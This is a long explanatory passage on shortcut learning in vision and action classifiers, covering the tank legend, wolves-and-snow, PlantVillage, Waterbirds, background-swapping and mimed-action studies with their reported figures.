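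The link between Fredkin and this project is weaker than the rest of the argument. Fredkin remembered a net that someone had trained, but Kanal wrote that his group set the weights by statistical methods instead of iterative training, so Fredkin may have heard a different talk. Branwen doubts that there were many other candidates, but at least one other document describes similar work. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, a declassified report in the CIA's archive, lists an "Adaptive Learning Program" and "Tanks-Versus-Background Experiments" among its contents, though nothing connects it with a failure over brightness. The usual version of the story has no support, but some early network may have done what Fredkin suspected.

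### Could it happen now?

Branwen also argues that the story exaggerates a real problem. Writing about the networks of 2017, Branwen thought that one was unlikely to learn brightness alone and still reach practical use, for several reasons:

- Builders commonly standardise the brightness of their images and train on randomly brightened, darkened and cropped copies.
- Convolutional networks are biased towards edges and shapes, and builders usually start from a pretrained one.
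- Heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the answer, should reveal a network that ignores the tank.

Branwen adds that networks often work well on data from new sources. In a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, an older kind of classifier trained to find cars in one photo collection scored 57% on that collection and still scored 36% on another.

These arguments are stronger for large, carefully built systems than for a classifier made in an afternoon. Standardising brightness helps only if it treats each photo separately. Suppose the tank photos have an average brightness of 150 and the others 100. Subtracting the overall average of 125 from every photo leaves +25 and −25, which separates the classes as well as before. Subtracting each photo's own average removes this difference, but not differences in how brightness varies within a photo. Tongloy and Jomtarak (2026), in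 *Seeing Why*, did this with an unusual classifier built from simulated optical and quantum components. It still relied on a shortcut, the dark frame around photos of one class, until they cropped the photos.

Heatmaps sometimes catch the mistake. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles in the alcohol formed different patterns on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a heatmap revealed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. A beginner may never make a heatmap, though, and a highlighted area does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that five popular methods highlighted a watermark even for models that had never seen one in training.

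Dietterich's case is closer to the tank story than anything in the Army's records. It began with a common way of organising work, photographing all of one class and then all of the next, which makes the day, the light and the state of the equipment correlate with the label. Dietterich advised randomising the order even without knowing what might otherwise go wrong.

The claim that pretrained networks resist relying on brightness has also been partially tested. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, reported on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that they had recreated the tank story. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and used them to further train CLIP, a large pretrained vision model. The resulting model separated 30 of the training images perfectly into tank and no tank. They then tested it on similar images in which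 brightness was less closely linked to tanks. When they ranked 30 of these from least to most tank-like, there was no longer a clear division, and the "tank" side held more pictures without a tank than with one.

Leask and colleagues concluded that the model relied on brightness. This is plausible, and the result shows that pretraining on a huge dataset does not always prevent this kind of failure. But the evidence is thin. The experiment advertised the company's own method for finding alternative rules, and they gave no accuracy figures and few technical details. They also did not test the effect of changing only the brightness of a picture, so the model may have relied on something else that goes with a bright day, such as blue sky or hard shadows. Their version of CLIP was not a convolutional network, so Branwen's point about edges remains untested.

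### The wolves in the snow

A second famous story is about a network that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but learned to detect snow. This one happened, but people often retell it as an accident. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained the classifier badly to find out whether people would notice.

Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 training photos by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Like beginners' classifiers, theirs was a simple model on top of a pretrained network, Google's Inception. On 60 further photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. It may therefore have depended on brightness in one part of the image as much as on snow. The classifier used the output of an early layer of Inception, and early layers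 mostly detect colours, edges and simple textures. Beginners' tools use a much later layer, so the experiment doesn't show how easily classifiers built with them would make the same mistake.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course each saw ten photos with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The classifier had mislabelled a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photos with explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one picture and shows which parts of the picture mattered most.

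| Out of 27 students | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

Fewer than half of these trained students named the snow at first, although both errors were evidence for it. The explanations probably account for much of the rise to 25. But every student answered the same questions about the same ten photos twice, and no comparison group looked again without the explanations, so the second look may have contributed.

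### Average colour in large photo collections

Large datasets can contain a lighting or colour cue that nobody put there deliberately. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reduced each photo in two widely used collections, COCO and OpenImages, to its average red, green and blue values. They then trained a simple classifier on these values to predict whether annotators had described the person in the photo as male or female.

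Meister and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a higher "female" score to a random photo labelled female than to a random one labelled male. Guessing gives 50%. The classifier using only the three colour averages scored 58.0% in COCO and 59.1% in OpenImages, compared with 93.4% for a large network given whole COCO photos. They suggest that many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up and have lighter skin.

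The useful information was mostly in the colour. On COCO photos shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, a network reached 61.9% with colour but only 51.9% in greyscale, which keeps brightness and discards hue. A builder who checks only whether one class is darker than another could miss a colour cue like this.

At 58%, the averages are a weak cue, and Meister and colleagues measured only what can be inferred from the photos. They did not show that classifiers built for other purposes rely on this cue. But these are huge collections by many photographers, which should dilute any one person's habits. In a set of 40 photos from two sessions, with one class in each, average colour could identify the class every time.

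### How much a change of brightness costs

The clearest recent measurements come from a study of road surfaces. In *Towards Successful Implementation of Automated Raveling Detection*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to grade raveling, the loss of stones from asphalt, on a four-point scale. They cropped each of 1,883 training images in five ways to get 9,415. The images came from a laser scanner, and their shades of grey represent height. To imitate a change in lighting, they randomly shifted all the pixel values in an image up or down by 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice.

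| Training images for ResNet-50, a convolutional network | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, brightness shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the crops, chosen at random | 82.0% | 77.3% |
| 20% of the crops, chosen at random | 84.2% | 71.5% |
| All crops | 89.6% | 79.3% |
| All crops, with random flipping | 90.8% | 70.7% |
| All crops, with random brightness shifts | 91.1% | 91.0% |

Shifting the brightness by 2% of the scale lowered the network's accuracy by about ten percentage points when it had trained on all the crops. The accuracy of a random forest, an older method that works from 606 measurements of each image, fell by about six points, from 87.7% to 81.3%. Adding training images with the same lighting did not reliably help the network. Flipping the training images improved its accuracy on the ordinary test but reduced it on the shifted one. Training with shifted brightness removed almost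 all of the loss.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the network to photos of the same stretch of a Georgia highway from three successive years. Between 2014 and 2015 the average pixel value fell from 124.03 to 122.21, and the network classified less of the road as undamaged. In 2016 it classified more of the road as undamaged than in 2015, which could not be right because nobody had repaired the surface. After they retrained it with random changes in brightness and contrast, the results for the three years were more consistent. They had no correct labels for these images, so the improved consistency does not show that the classifications were correct.

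It is unclear whether the network had learned a shortcut. If brightness had correlated with damage grade in the training data, the network should tend to assign darker images to particular grades, and it did grade some undamaged sections in 2015 as "low" damage. But a coverage gap would explain the overall accuracies equally well, since the training data did not include the shifted values.

Changes in real light do more than add a constant to every pixel. In *SNAP* (2025), a benchmark that varies camera settings and illumination, every image classifier did worse on photos that were too dark or too bright, and darkness reduced accuracy more. Larger networks with more training data lost less accuracy. Every network with more than 80% accuracy had learned from at least 400 million images. The MobileNet in beginners' tools learned from only millions, so it is probably among the more vulnerable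 to changes in light.

The best recent evidence for a beginner-sized classifier is less exact. In *WebSerial Vision Training for Microcontrollers* (2026), Jeremy Ellis, a high school robotics teacher, trained a small network in the browser to recognise a cup, a pen or neither from about 30 pictures of each. He repeated this five times with new pictures. The average score was 95.6% on held-out pictures, while on live camera images it was 98% for the cup, 87% for the empty scene and 83% for the pen. Ellis attributes the gap to small changes in distance, angle and light, but did not test them separately. Each held-out set contained only nine pictures, so one error changed the score by 11 points.

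Ellis does not consider dependence on lighting a defect. A classifier for one workbench can learn that workbench's light, and one trained in near-darkness recognised a cup in the same conditions with 95% confidence. Lighting cannot become a shortcut for telling classes apart as long as every class has the same light.

### Why poses and movements are less exposed

Lighting affects a pose classifier only through the program that finds the joints. In *Evaluation Protocols and Validation for Cameras in Indoor Healthcare Monitoring* (2026), two joint finders became less accurate in reduced light with all four cameras tested. Furniture in the room lowered their scores by a further 3.0 to 7.7%. The furniture result somewhat supports the idea that clutter could have disrupted the teenagers' fighting game by causing joints to be misplaced, if the game used joints.

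Pose estimation gets far worse in near-darkness. *UDAPose* (2026) introduces a method designed for low light and scores it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when joints are placed closer to their true positions. In the darkest pictures, the new method scored 11.7 and an earlier one 3.4, and the earlier methods produced fragmented, anatomically impossible bodies. In pictures this dark, the error arises in locating the joints, before the pose classifier runs, so it doesn't depend on what the classifier has learned.

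Lighting could still become a shortcut through the joint finder. If someone films the kicks by day and the punches in the evening, the joint finder may assign lower confidence to the punches or place their joints less steadily. A classifier that receives the confidence values could then learn that low confidence means "punch". Leaving those values out would remove the most direct cue, but the joints could still be unsteady.

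Lighting does not directly affect an accelerometer, so the one in the basketball glove would give the same readings in a dark gym as in a bright one if the player moved the same way.

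## Backgrounds in still images: how much of the label they give away

Putting the same plain background behind every object may not stop a classifier from using the background to predict the label. One example is PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,305 photos of single leaves from 14 crop species. The photographers laid each leaf on a grey or black background and took the pictures outdoors with one digital camera. Each of the 38 classes pairs a crop with a disease or with good health, such as "potato, late blight". Many researchers have reported accuracies above 98% on this collection, but a few pixels of the background are enough to predict the class about half the time.

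### Eight pixels without a leaf

Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, reduced every photo to eight pixels, one from each corner and the middle of each side. These pixels make up less than 0.1% of the background and contain no information about the disease. Noyan trained a random forest with default settings on a random 80% of the reduced photos and tested it on the rest. It classified 49.0% of them correctly, compared with the 2.6% expected from guessing uniformly at random among the 38 classes.

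As a control, Noyan did the same with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits centred on a uniform background. The eight pixels gave 11.7% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, so the method does not give high accuracy when the background is uninformative. The 2.6% guessing baseline for PlantVillage is slightly too low, because the classes differ in size and always naming the largest would do better, but no class makes up close to half of the photos.

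A leaf disease has no natural connection with a grey sheet, so the link between them must come from how people took the photos. Noyan calls this capture bias and contrasts it with background bias, which arises because things have typical surroundings, such as water for fish. If the photographers worked through one crop or disease at a time, as Dietterich's students did with their insects, the photos in each class would share the lighting of the day they were taken.

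The experiment proves that the background contains information about the label, but not that the networks that scored 98% used it. In a 2016 study that Noyan cites, Mohanty and colleagues removed the backgrounds and lost less than one percentage point, so their network evidently did not depend on them. Its accuracy still fell from 99% to 31% on leaf photos from other online sources. Noyan's explanation is that light and focus affect the leaf as well as the sheet, so removing the sheet leaves part of the spurious cue.

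To support this, Noyan also trained models on a single number per photo, its blur. They scored 11.7% using the blur of the whole photo, 10.0% using only the leaf's and 10.8% using only the background's. This is much weaker evidence than the eight-pixel result, because a model could get a good part of such a low score by always guessing the largest class. The fall to 31% could also be due to a gap in what the training photos cover, since photos from elsewhere differ from PlantVillage's in many other ways.

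A score of 98% on a random split of PlantVillage therefore shows only that a network can sort PlantVillage photos. To find out how well it recognises diseases, Noyan recommends testing it on photos from the place where farmers will use it.

Adding photos can make the background reveal more of the label. One research group extended the collection to 58 classes, of which 18 contained only field photos, 28 only laboratory photos and 12 a mixture. A network that detects a field setting can rule out the 28 laboratory-only classes.

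More recently, Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) tested a network on backgrounds alone, in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*. They used 15 of the classes and removed or replaced the background in two thirds of the images during the last stage of training. The network then scored 99.0% on ordinary photos, 96.6% on leaves alone and 23.6% on backgrounds alone. They compare the last figure with a chance level of 6.7%, but the largest class makes up 15.5% of their images, and their masks can leave the leaf's outline visible. The network's remaining reliance on the background may therefore be small. They give no background-only score from before the last stage of training, so it is unknown how much that stage reduced the reliance.

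### Cutting out objects and swapping what is behind them

It is easier to show that a background contains information about the label than to show that a classifier uses it. Testing whether a classifier uses the background requires changing the background while keeping the object the same. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) with photos from ImageNet, a large labelled collection used to pretrain many networks. They grouped some of its classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish.

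Xiao and colleagues made the background-only pictures by blacking out the rectangles that ImageNet's annotators had drawn around the objects, or by covering them with copies of a strip from elsewhere in the photo. They avoided programs that fill the gap with natural-looking content, because such a program might have learned that flowers usually have insects on them and add one. To swap backgrounds, they used software to trace each object's outline, pasted the object onto a background from another photo, and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.

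Networks trained only on backgrounds scored about 40 to 50% on ordinary photos, compared with 11% for guessing among nine classes. Some of this accuracy comes from object size rather than scenery, because the black rectangle that hides the object also shows how large it is. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only pictures, which suggests how much size alone can reveal about the label.

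The next question was what happens to a network that has learned from whole photos and can see the object. These are the results for ResNet-50 after training on a larger set of photos from the nine classes:

| Test picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photo | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% |
| Object on black | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
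| Object on a background from one particular wrong class | 71.2% |
| Background only, with the object covered by background | 43.6% |

Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges, which could lower accuracy by themselves, so Xiao and colleagues compare the two kinds of pasted picture with each other rather than with the ordinary photos. This network's accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower with a random background than with one of the right class. It was also lower with a random background than with plain black, so the wrong scene caused errors beyond those from losing a helpful hint.

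In the same comparison, accuracy fell by 13 to 22 points for the five networks trained on the nine classes, and by 6 to 14 points for five trained on all of ImageNet. In the second group, a small version of MobileNet lost the most, falling from 69.7% to 56.1%. Teachable Machine's image classifiers are also built on a MobileNet, though possibly a different version.

Xiao and colleagues varied the amount of training data sixteenfold. More photos of the same kind raised accuracy on every test, but swapping backgrounds still lowered it by almost the same amount. One would expect this if the extra photos repeat the link between object and scene.

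For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made the network name the background's class. This is a worst case, since they searched many backgrounds for each object. In ordinary photos, the background misled the network only about 3% of the time, while the network needed the background to classify about 35% of photos correctly.

### Waterbirds and the worst-served group

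Xiao and colleagues measured links between object and background that were already in ImageNet. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds, in which they set the strength of the link themselves. Waterbirds has become a standard test for spurious cues.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of one photo collection and pasted onto scenes from another. It has two classes, waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, and landbirds, which include all other birds. The water scenes show oceans or lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching scene. There are 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each class appears equally often on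 both scenes.

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it finds water would be right for 95% of the training images. Its accuracy on waterbirds on land would be zero. The average hides this because of how it weights the groups:

average accuracy = Σ (share of group g) × (accuracy on group g).

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training images when they compute the average, so a drop from 100% to 60% on this group lowers the average by only about half a point. Researchers therefore also report **worst-group accuracy**, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

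This network had scored 100% on every group in the training set, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had evidently memorised the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the training images, the network averaged 93.8% on the test set but got only 6.7% of its worst group right, which is close to what the pure water rule would score.

Some of the gap between groups is not caused by the background. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of mismatched scenes. They tested it on the same cut-out birds against both kinds of scene.

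| Mismatched share of each class in training | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% (the usual version) | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

In the version with no link between bird and scene, the scene made almost no difference, but the network still did worse on waterbirds, which are rarer in the training set and may be harder to recognise. In the usual version, accuracy on the same waterbirds fell from 91% on water to 46% on land, so the scene must account for the drop. Even when trained without mismatched images, the network classified some of them correctly, and Le and colleagues conclude that it had learned something about birds as well as scenery.

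Worst-group accuracy is a rougher measure than its decimals suggest. Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and Le and colleagues report 63% with different training settings. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), which also uses a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, reports that one method's worst-group score fell by about 34.7% when the mix of species in the rare group changed. A good score on one set of test birds therefore may not extend to others.

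Waterbirds is also artificial, because its birds were pasted onto backgrounds from other photos. Le and colleagues repeated their tests on ISIC, a collection of real photos of skin growths. Nearly half of the benign growths in its training set have a coloured calibration patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. When the researchers inserted patches into test photos of malignant growths, ResNet-18 classified 37% of them correctly, compared with 57% without a patch. Among benign growths, it was right for 99% of those with a patch and 92% of those without. The patch shifted predictions towards "benign" in both classes, which is consistent with the model using it as a shortcut.

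### Noise in the object, noise behind it

Xiao and colleagues compared mostly convolutional networks. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and combine information from all of them. Annotators had outlined the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photos of ten classes, such as cars, cats and ships. The researchers added random noise either inside or outside the outline, which is a gentler change than swapping backgrounds.

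They built each classifier much as Teachable Machine does, on top of a frozen pretrained network. All of them scored at least 90% on clean photos. To compare networks that tolerate noise to different degrees, Moayeri and colleagues defined relative foreground sensitivity:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)).

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise in the background, a_fg the accuracy with noise in the object, and ā the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average, so RFS lies between −1 and 1. If a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, ā is 70% and RFS is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. A negative value means noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise in the object does.

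On average, noise in the object did more harm than noise in the background, but the training method made a large difference. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) was lowest for convolutional networks trained on images altered to fool them, a method called adversarial training. This defence may therefore make networks rely more on the background. RFS also tended to be lower for networks trained without class labels, including CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. Transformers became relatively less sensitive to the background as the noise increased, while most convolutional networks did not.

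RFS also varied by class. It was low for ships and birds across networks, and the background was often more important than the object for these classes. Heatmaps highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. The heatmaps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree for all the networks, even though the networks' RFS differed widely, so a builder comparing them by heatmap alone would have missed the difference.

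Noise is an indirect measure because it may disturb a network's processing of the whole picture. A fall in accuracy therefore does not show whether the network had used the water to recognise the ship. The swapping experiments give better evidence, because a network that relies on the background makes a predictable mistake.

### Pretrained networks in 2025 and 2026

Newer pretrained networks still depend on the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 networks, including convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photos, filled in the gaps, and checked by eye that the resulting scenes looked convincing. Six representative networks, choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, identified the missing object in 13.3% of these scenes on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

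Bersch and colleagues then pasted other objects into the scenes, ranging from closely related to the original object to very different. They measured relatedness by how similarly ten trained networks represent two classes. Accuracy fell steadily as the object and the scene became less related, by 9 to 19 percentage points from the best-matched pairs to the worst. All 35 networks followed this trend, including CLIP, which learns from captions. Nature scenes mostly made a foreign object harder to recognise, but some scenes with human surroundings made it easier. The trend also depends on how relatedness is measured, since distances based on word meanings gave different curves.

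The size of the object matters even more. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) placed objects in the centre of a picture, either on their original background, with the original object painted out, or on a random one. When the object filled a quarter of the picture, ResNet-50's accuracy was 65.9% on the original background and 46.6% on a random one. When it filled a sixteenth, the figures were 38.6% and 8.7%. A transformer initialised from CLIP lost at least as much accuracy.

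These pictures are somewhat unnatural because Fatima and colleagues pasted whole rectangles rather than objects cut out along their outlines. But the result makes sense, since a small object takes up fewer pixels and leaves more of the scene visible. Standing far back from a laptop camera while training a classifier may have a similar effect, and children who held their origami close to the lens were reducing that risk.

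Retraining a modern network on biased photos brings the problem back in full. Le and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained networks, including two transformers, on the standard version of Waterbirds. The networks' average accuracy on the test set was 83 to 89%, without Sagawa and colleagues' weighting, but their accuracy on their worst groups was only 46 to 70%. The transformers scored 65% and 66% on their worst groups, no better than the best convolutional network.

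Some image-language models can classify birds without any training on Waterbirds, because they take a written description of each class. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tried three models this way:

| Model, without training on Waterbirds | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| SAM3, a model that outlines objects from a description | 64.1% | 38.0% |
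| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | 86.5% | 70.6% |

Qwen3-VL, which can follow instructions and reason in words before it answers, did much worse when it was not told to ignore the background. Knowing in advance which cue is spurious evidently helps, but people who build classifiers often don't know this. Qwen3-VL dates from 2025, and stronger models from late 2026 may do better.

CLIP was not trained on the 95% pairing, so any link it makes between water and waterbirds must come from the pictures and captions in its own training data. *SAGE* (2025), which proposes a remedy, argues that because captions rarely mention the scenery, the model comes to associate land backgrounds with descriptions of landbirds, and so matches a waterbird in a forest to "a photo of a landbird". This is plausible, but "landbird" is also an unusual word, and a model that has not fully learned its meaning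 could score low even with the right background.

CLIP did far better on Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of landscape. Its overall accuracy was 92 to 97% and its worst-group accuracy was 80 to 92%, depending on the version of the test. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dog pictures are common in CLIP's training data and that none of these breeds is strongly associated with a particular landscape. A model's reliance on backgrounds therefore varies between datasets, and a good result with dogs is little evidence of how well it will do with birds.

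### When the background is fair evidence

An obvious objection to all these tests is that backgrounds carry information. Ships are usually on water, so a person who sees a blurred shape at sea is right to think of a ship. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that people also use context, and may need it when an object is blurred or distorted. Moayeri and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing spurious cues reduced accuracy and affected some groups more than others, and conclude that such cues are not always harmful.

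Training a network to rely less on the background can make it less accurate on ordinary photos. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images with randomly swapped backgrounds, its accuracy on swapped test images rose from 53.6% to 71.5%, but its accuracy on ordinary photos fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. Part of that loss may come from training on composite images instead of natural ones. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) also reports that suppressing the background lowers accuracy on ordinary data.

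The background can apparently help one model name objects and hinder another. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), the image-language model LLaVA named objects correctly 62% of the time in full scenes and 71% of the time when the background was masked. Masking lowered the accuracy of another model, InternVL, from 91% to 76%.

A little probability shows how much weight a background deserves. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and the bird's appearance and the scene give independent evidence once the class is fixed. Then

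odds of waterbird to landbird = (odds from the bird's appearance) × P(scene | waterbird) / P(scene | landbird).

In the Waterbirds training set, water appears behind 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, so a water background multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and a forest background divides them by 19. If the bird is too blurred to favor either class, guessing from the background is the best policy and will be right 95% of the time, as long as birds and backgrounds are still paired at these rates.

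Suppose a photo shows a duck on a forest path, and the forest favours "landbird" by 19 to 1. If the duck's appearance favours "waterbird" by only 4 to 1, the combined odds favour "landbird" by 19 to 4. If the duck is in plain view and its appearance favours "waterbird" by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds favour "waterbird" by about 53 to 1. A classifier that still answers "landbird" in the second case is giving the background too much weight or has learned too little about what ducks look like.

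In the test set, both scenes are equally common for each class, so the correct factor is 1 and the scene should not affect the prediction. The classifier cannot detect this change, so it still relies on the background. That was reasonable for the training data but is a mistake wherever classes and backgrounds are paired differently.

Whether the pairing will hold in new pictures depends largely on how it arose. Most people photograph ships on water, so that link will often hold for a new photographer's pictures. The links in PlantVillage, and the hypothetical link between kicks and the corridor, arose from how someone collected the pictures, so there is no reason to expect them elsewhere. Noyan's distinction between background bias and capture bias is useful because capture bias is almost never fair evidence about the object.

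Relying on a natural link between an object and its background can still be a mistake if the exceptions matter most. A camera that watches for cows on a railway line has to detect them outside their usual surroundings, so high average accuracy on cows in fields and meadows would not show that it works. The builder has to say, based on the classifier's purpose, whether it must handle unusual surroundings.

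*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* proposes assessing the object separately, then combining the result with a prediction that includes the context. Tools like Teachable Machine don't separate the two, so how much their classifiers rely on the background depends mostly on the training photos.

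## Action and gesture recognition from video: scenery, company and performer

Unlike an image classifier, a video classifier receives many frames and could use the movement instead of the surroundings. Researchers have tested whether it does by hiding the person, changing the place, or filming actions without their usual objects.

### Hiding the person

*Human Action Recognition without Human* (He, Shirakabe and colleagues, 2016) used UCF101, a collection of 13,320 YouTube clips in 101 classes, many of them sports or music-making. The classifier had one part for the appearance of single frames and another for movement between frames. Without retraining it, the researchers blacked out the middle of every frame, where the person usually is. It still classified 47.4% of the test clips correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing.

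The mask was crude and left part of the person visible in 29% of the clips. Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019), in *Mimetics*, did something similar with Kinetics, a larger collection with 400 classes. They used tracking software to follow people through each clip and painted the rectangle around each person grey. Both teams also tried hiding everything except the person's part of the frame.

| Accuracy after training on whole clips | UCF101 | Kinetics |
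|---|---|---|
| Whole frame visible | 84.3% | 74.5% |
| Person hidden | 47.4% | 38.7% |
| Everything else hidden | 56.9% | 45.7% |

In both collections, hiding the person lowered accuracy more than hiding the rest of the frame, so the classifiers did use the part containing the person. That part also includes some background, though. Weinzaepfel and Rogez point out that a rectangle around a skier contains a lot of snow.

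These scores show how well a classifier performs when it loses information it had in training. To measure how much a network can learn from the surroundings alone, Weinzaepfel and Rogez trained a second network on clips with the people greyed out. It scored 65.7% on ordinary clips, only 8.8 percentage points below the network trained on whole clips. It did better than that network on a few actions, including the long jump (72% compared with 62%).

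Weinzaepfel and Rogez write that this network had never seen a human, which is probably an exaggeration. Their program found nobody in 15.3% of Kinetics clips, often because only a face or a hand was in view, and those clips presumably stayed unmasked. The grey rectangles also reveal where people are and how they move around. *Learning Human Action Recognition Representations Without Real Humans* (2023) describes more elaborate software that fills in the background behind a removed person, but even this sometimes leaves outlines, small figures or moving spectators.

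The surroundings should help less when many actions happen in the same room. *What Actions are Needed for Understanding Human Actions in Videos?* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and Gupta, 2017) studied Charades, a collection of home videos with 157 everyday activities. Here, too, removing the person from test videos hurt recognition more than removing everything else. Retraining on the person alone raised mean average precision from 15.6 to 17.9, on a scale from 0 to 100 that is higher when videos containing an activity rank above those that don't. Some of that improvement may have come from cropping, which also enlarges the person. On Kinetics, by contrast, removing the scenery lowered the score, from 74.5% for whole clips to 65.3% for a network trained and tested on the person's part of the frame.

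### Measuring and reducing reliance on the scene

Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, put a number on how much the scene gives away in a collection, using a measure from earlier work:

B = log(accuracy using scene features / accuracy by guessing).

The scene features came from a network trained to recognise places, and a simple action classifier took them as input. This classifier scored 59.7% on UCF101, where guessing gives 1.0%, so B is 4.09. B would be 0 if the scene were no help. For Diving48, which contains 48 kinds of dive in similar settings, B is 1.26. The UCF101 figure may somewhat overstate the effect of scenery, because the place network received the whole frame, including people and equipment.

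Choi and colleagues then tried to make a network rely less on the scene. During training, a second classifier tried to name the scene from the network's internal features, while the network learned to recognise the action and to make the second classifier fail:

loss = (error in naming the action) − 0.5 × (error in naming the scene).

They also trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over all actions when the people in a clip were masked out. After this training, the second classifier identified the scene correctly only 2.9% of the time, down from 29.7%. Guessing would be correct 0.3% of the time, so some information about the scene remained.

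The network also learned new collections better, which was the real test. Training it to ignore the scene raised its accuracy after further training on each collection, from 18.0% to 20.5% on Diving48, from 53.6% to 56.7% on HMDB-51, another general collection, and from 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF101. The relative improvement was larger where the scene was a weaker clue to the action, with a correlation of −0.90. That correlation comes from only seven data points across three collections, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. But its direction makes sense, because ignoring the scene brings little benefit when the scene usually indicates the correct action.

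### Mimed actions

People can recognise violin playing when it is mimed. Weinzaepfel and Rogez built the Mimetics dataset from 713 YouTube clips of mimed actions from 50 of the Kinetics classes. They trained several classifiers on ordinary Kinetics clips and used the mimes only for testing.

The network that scored 74.5% on Kinetics got 8.6% of the mimes right. A second classifier used pose features, the internal numbers that a pose estimator computes before it outputs joint positions. It managed only 32.8% on Kinetics but 14.2% on the mimes. (These figures average over classes, while those below count every clip equally.)

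| Mimed clips | Ordinary colour video | Pose features |
|---|---|---|
| All 713 | 8.4% | 14.3% |
| Actions that normally involve a large object | 6.7% | 17.5% |
| Actions with a small object or none | 11.2% | 9.0% |
| Performed by a mime artist | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Performed by someone else | 9.8% | 17.8% |

The second and third rows suggest that the colour network relied on large objects such as guitars and bows. One of its errors fits this explanation well. When someone mimed playing the piano on a cloth-covered table that looked like a massage table, the network classified the action as "massage back".

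Missing objects can't fully explain the failure, because the pose features also did badly. Part of the failure occurred because the training clips contained nothing like the exaggerated movements of mime artists. The task was also hard because the classifiers had to choose among 400 actions, some very similar. When Weinzaepfel and Rogez trained the pose classifier on only the 50 relevant classes, its score rose to 25.1%.

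Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, avoided most of these problems by keeping the movement the same across backgrounds. They recorded two actors with motion capture, transferred 86 mimed actions to an animated figure, and placed the figure against different backgrounds. A basketball shot, for example, appeared on a blank background, on a basketball court and in a living room. Image-language models and people then chose among four answers.

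| Correct answers | Blank background | Matching place | Wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3% | 68.6% | 37.2% |
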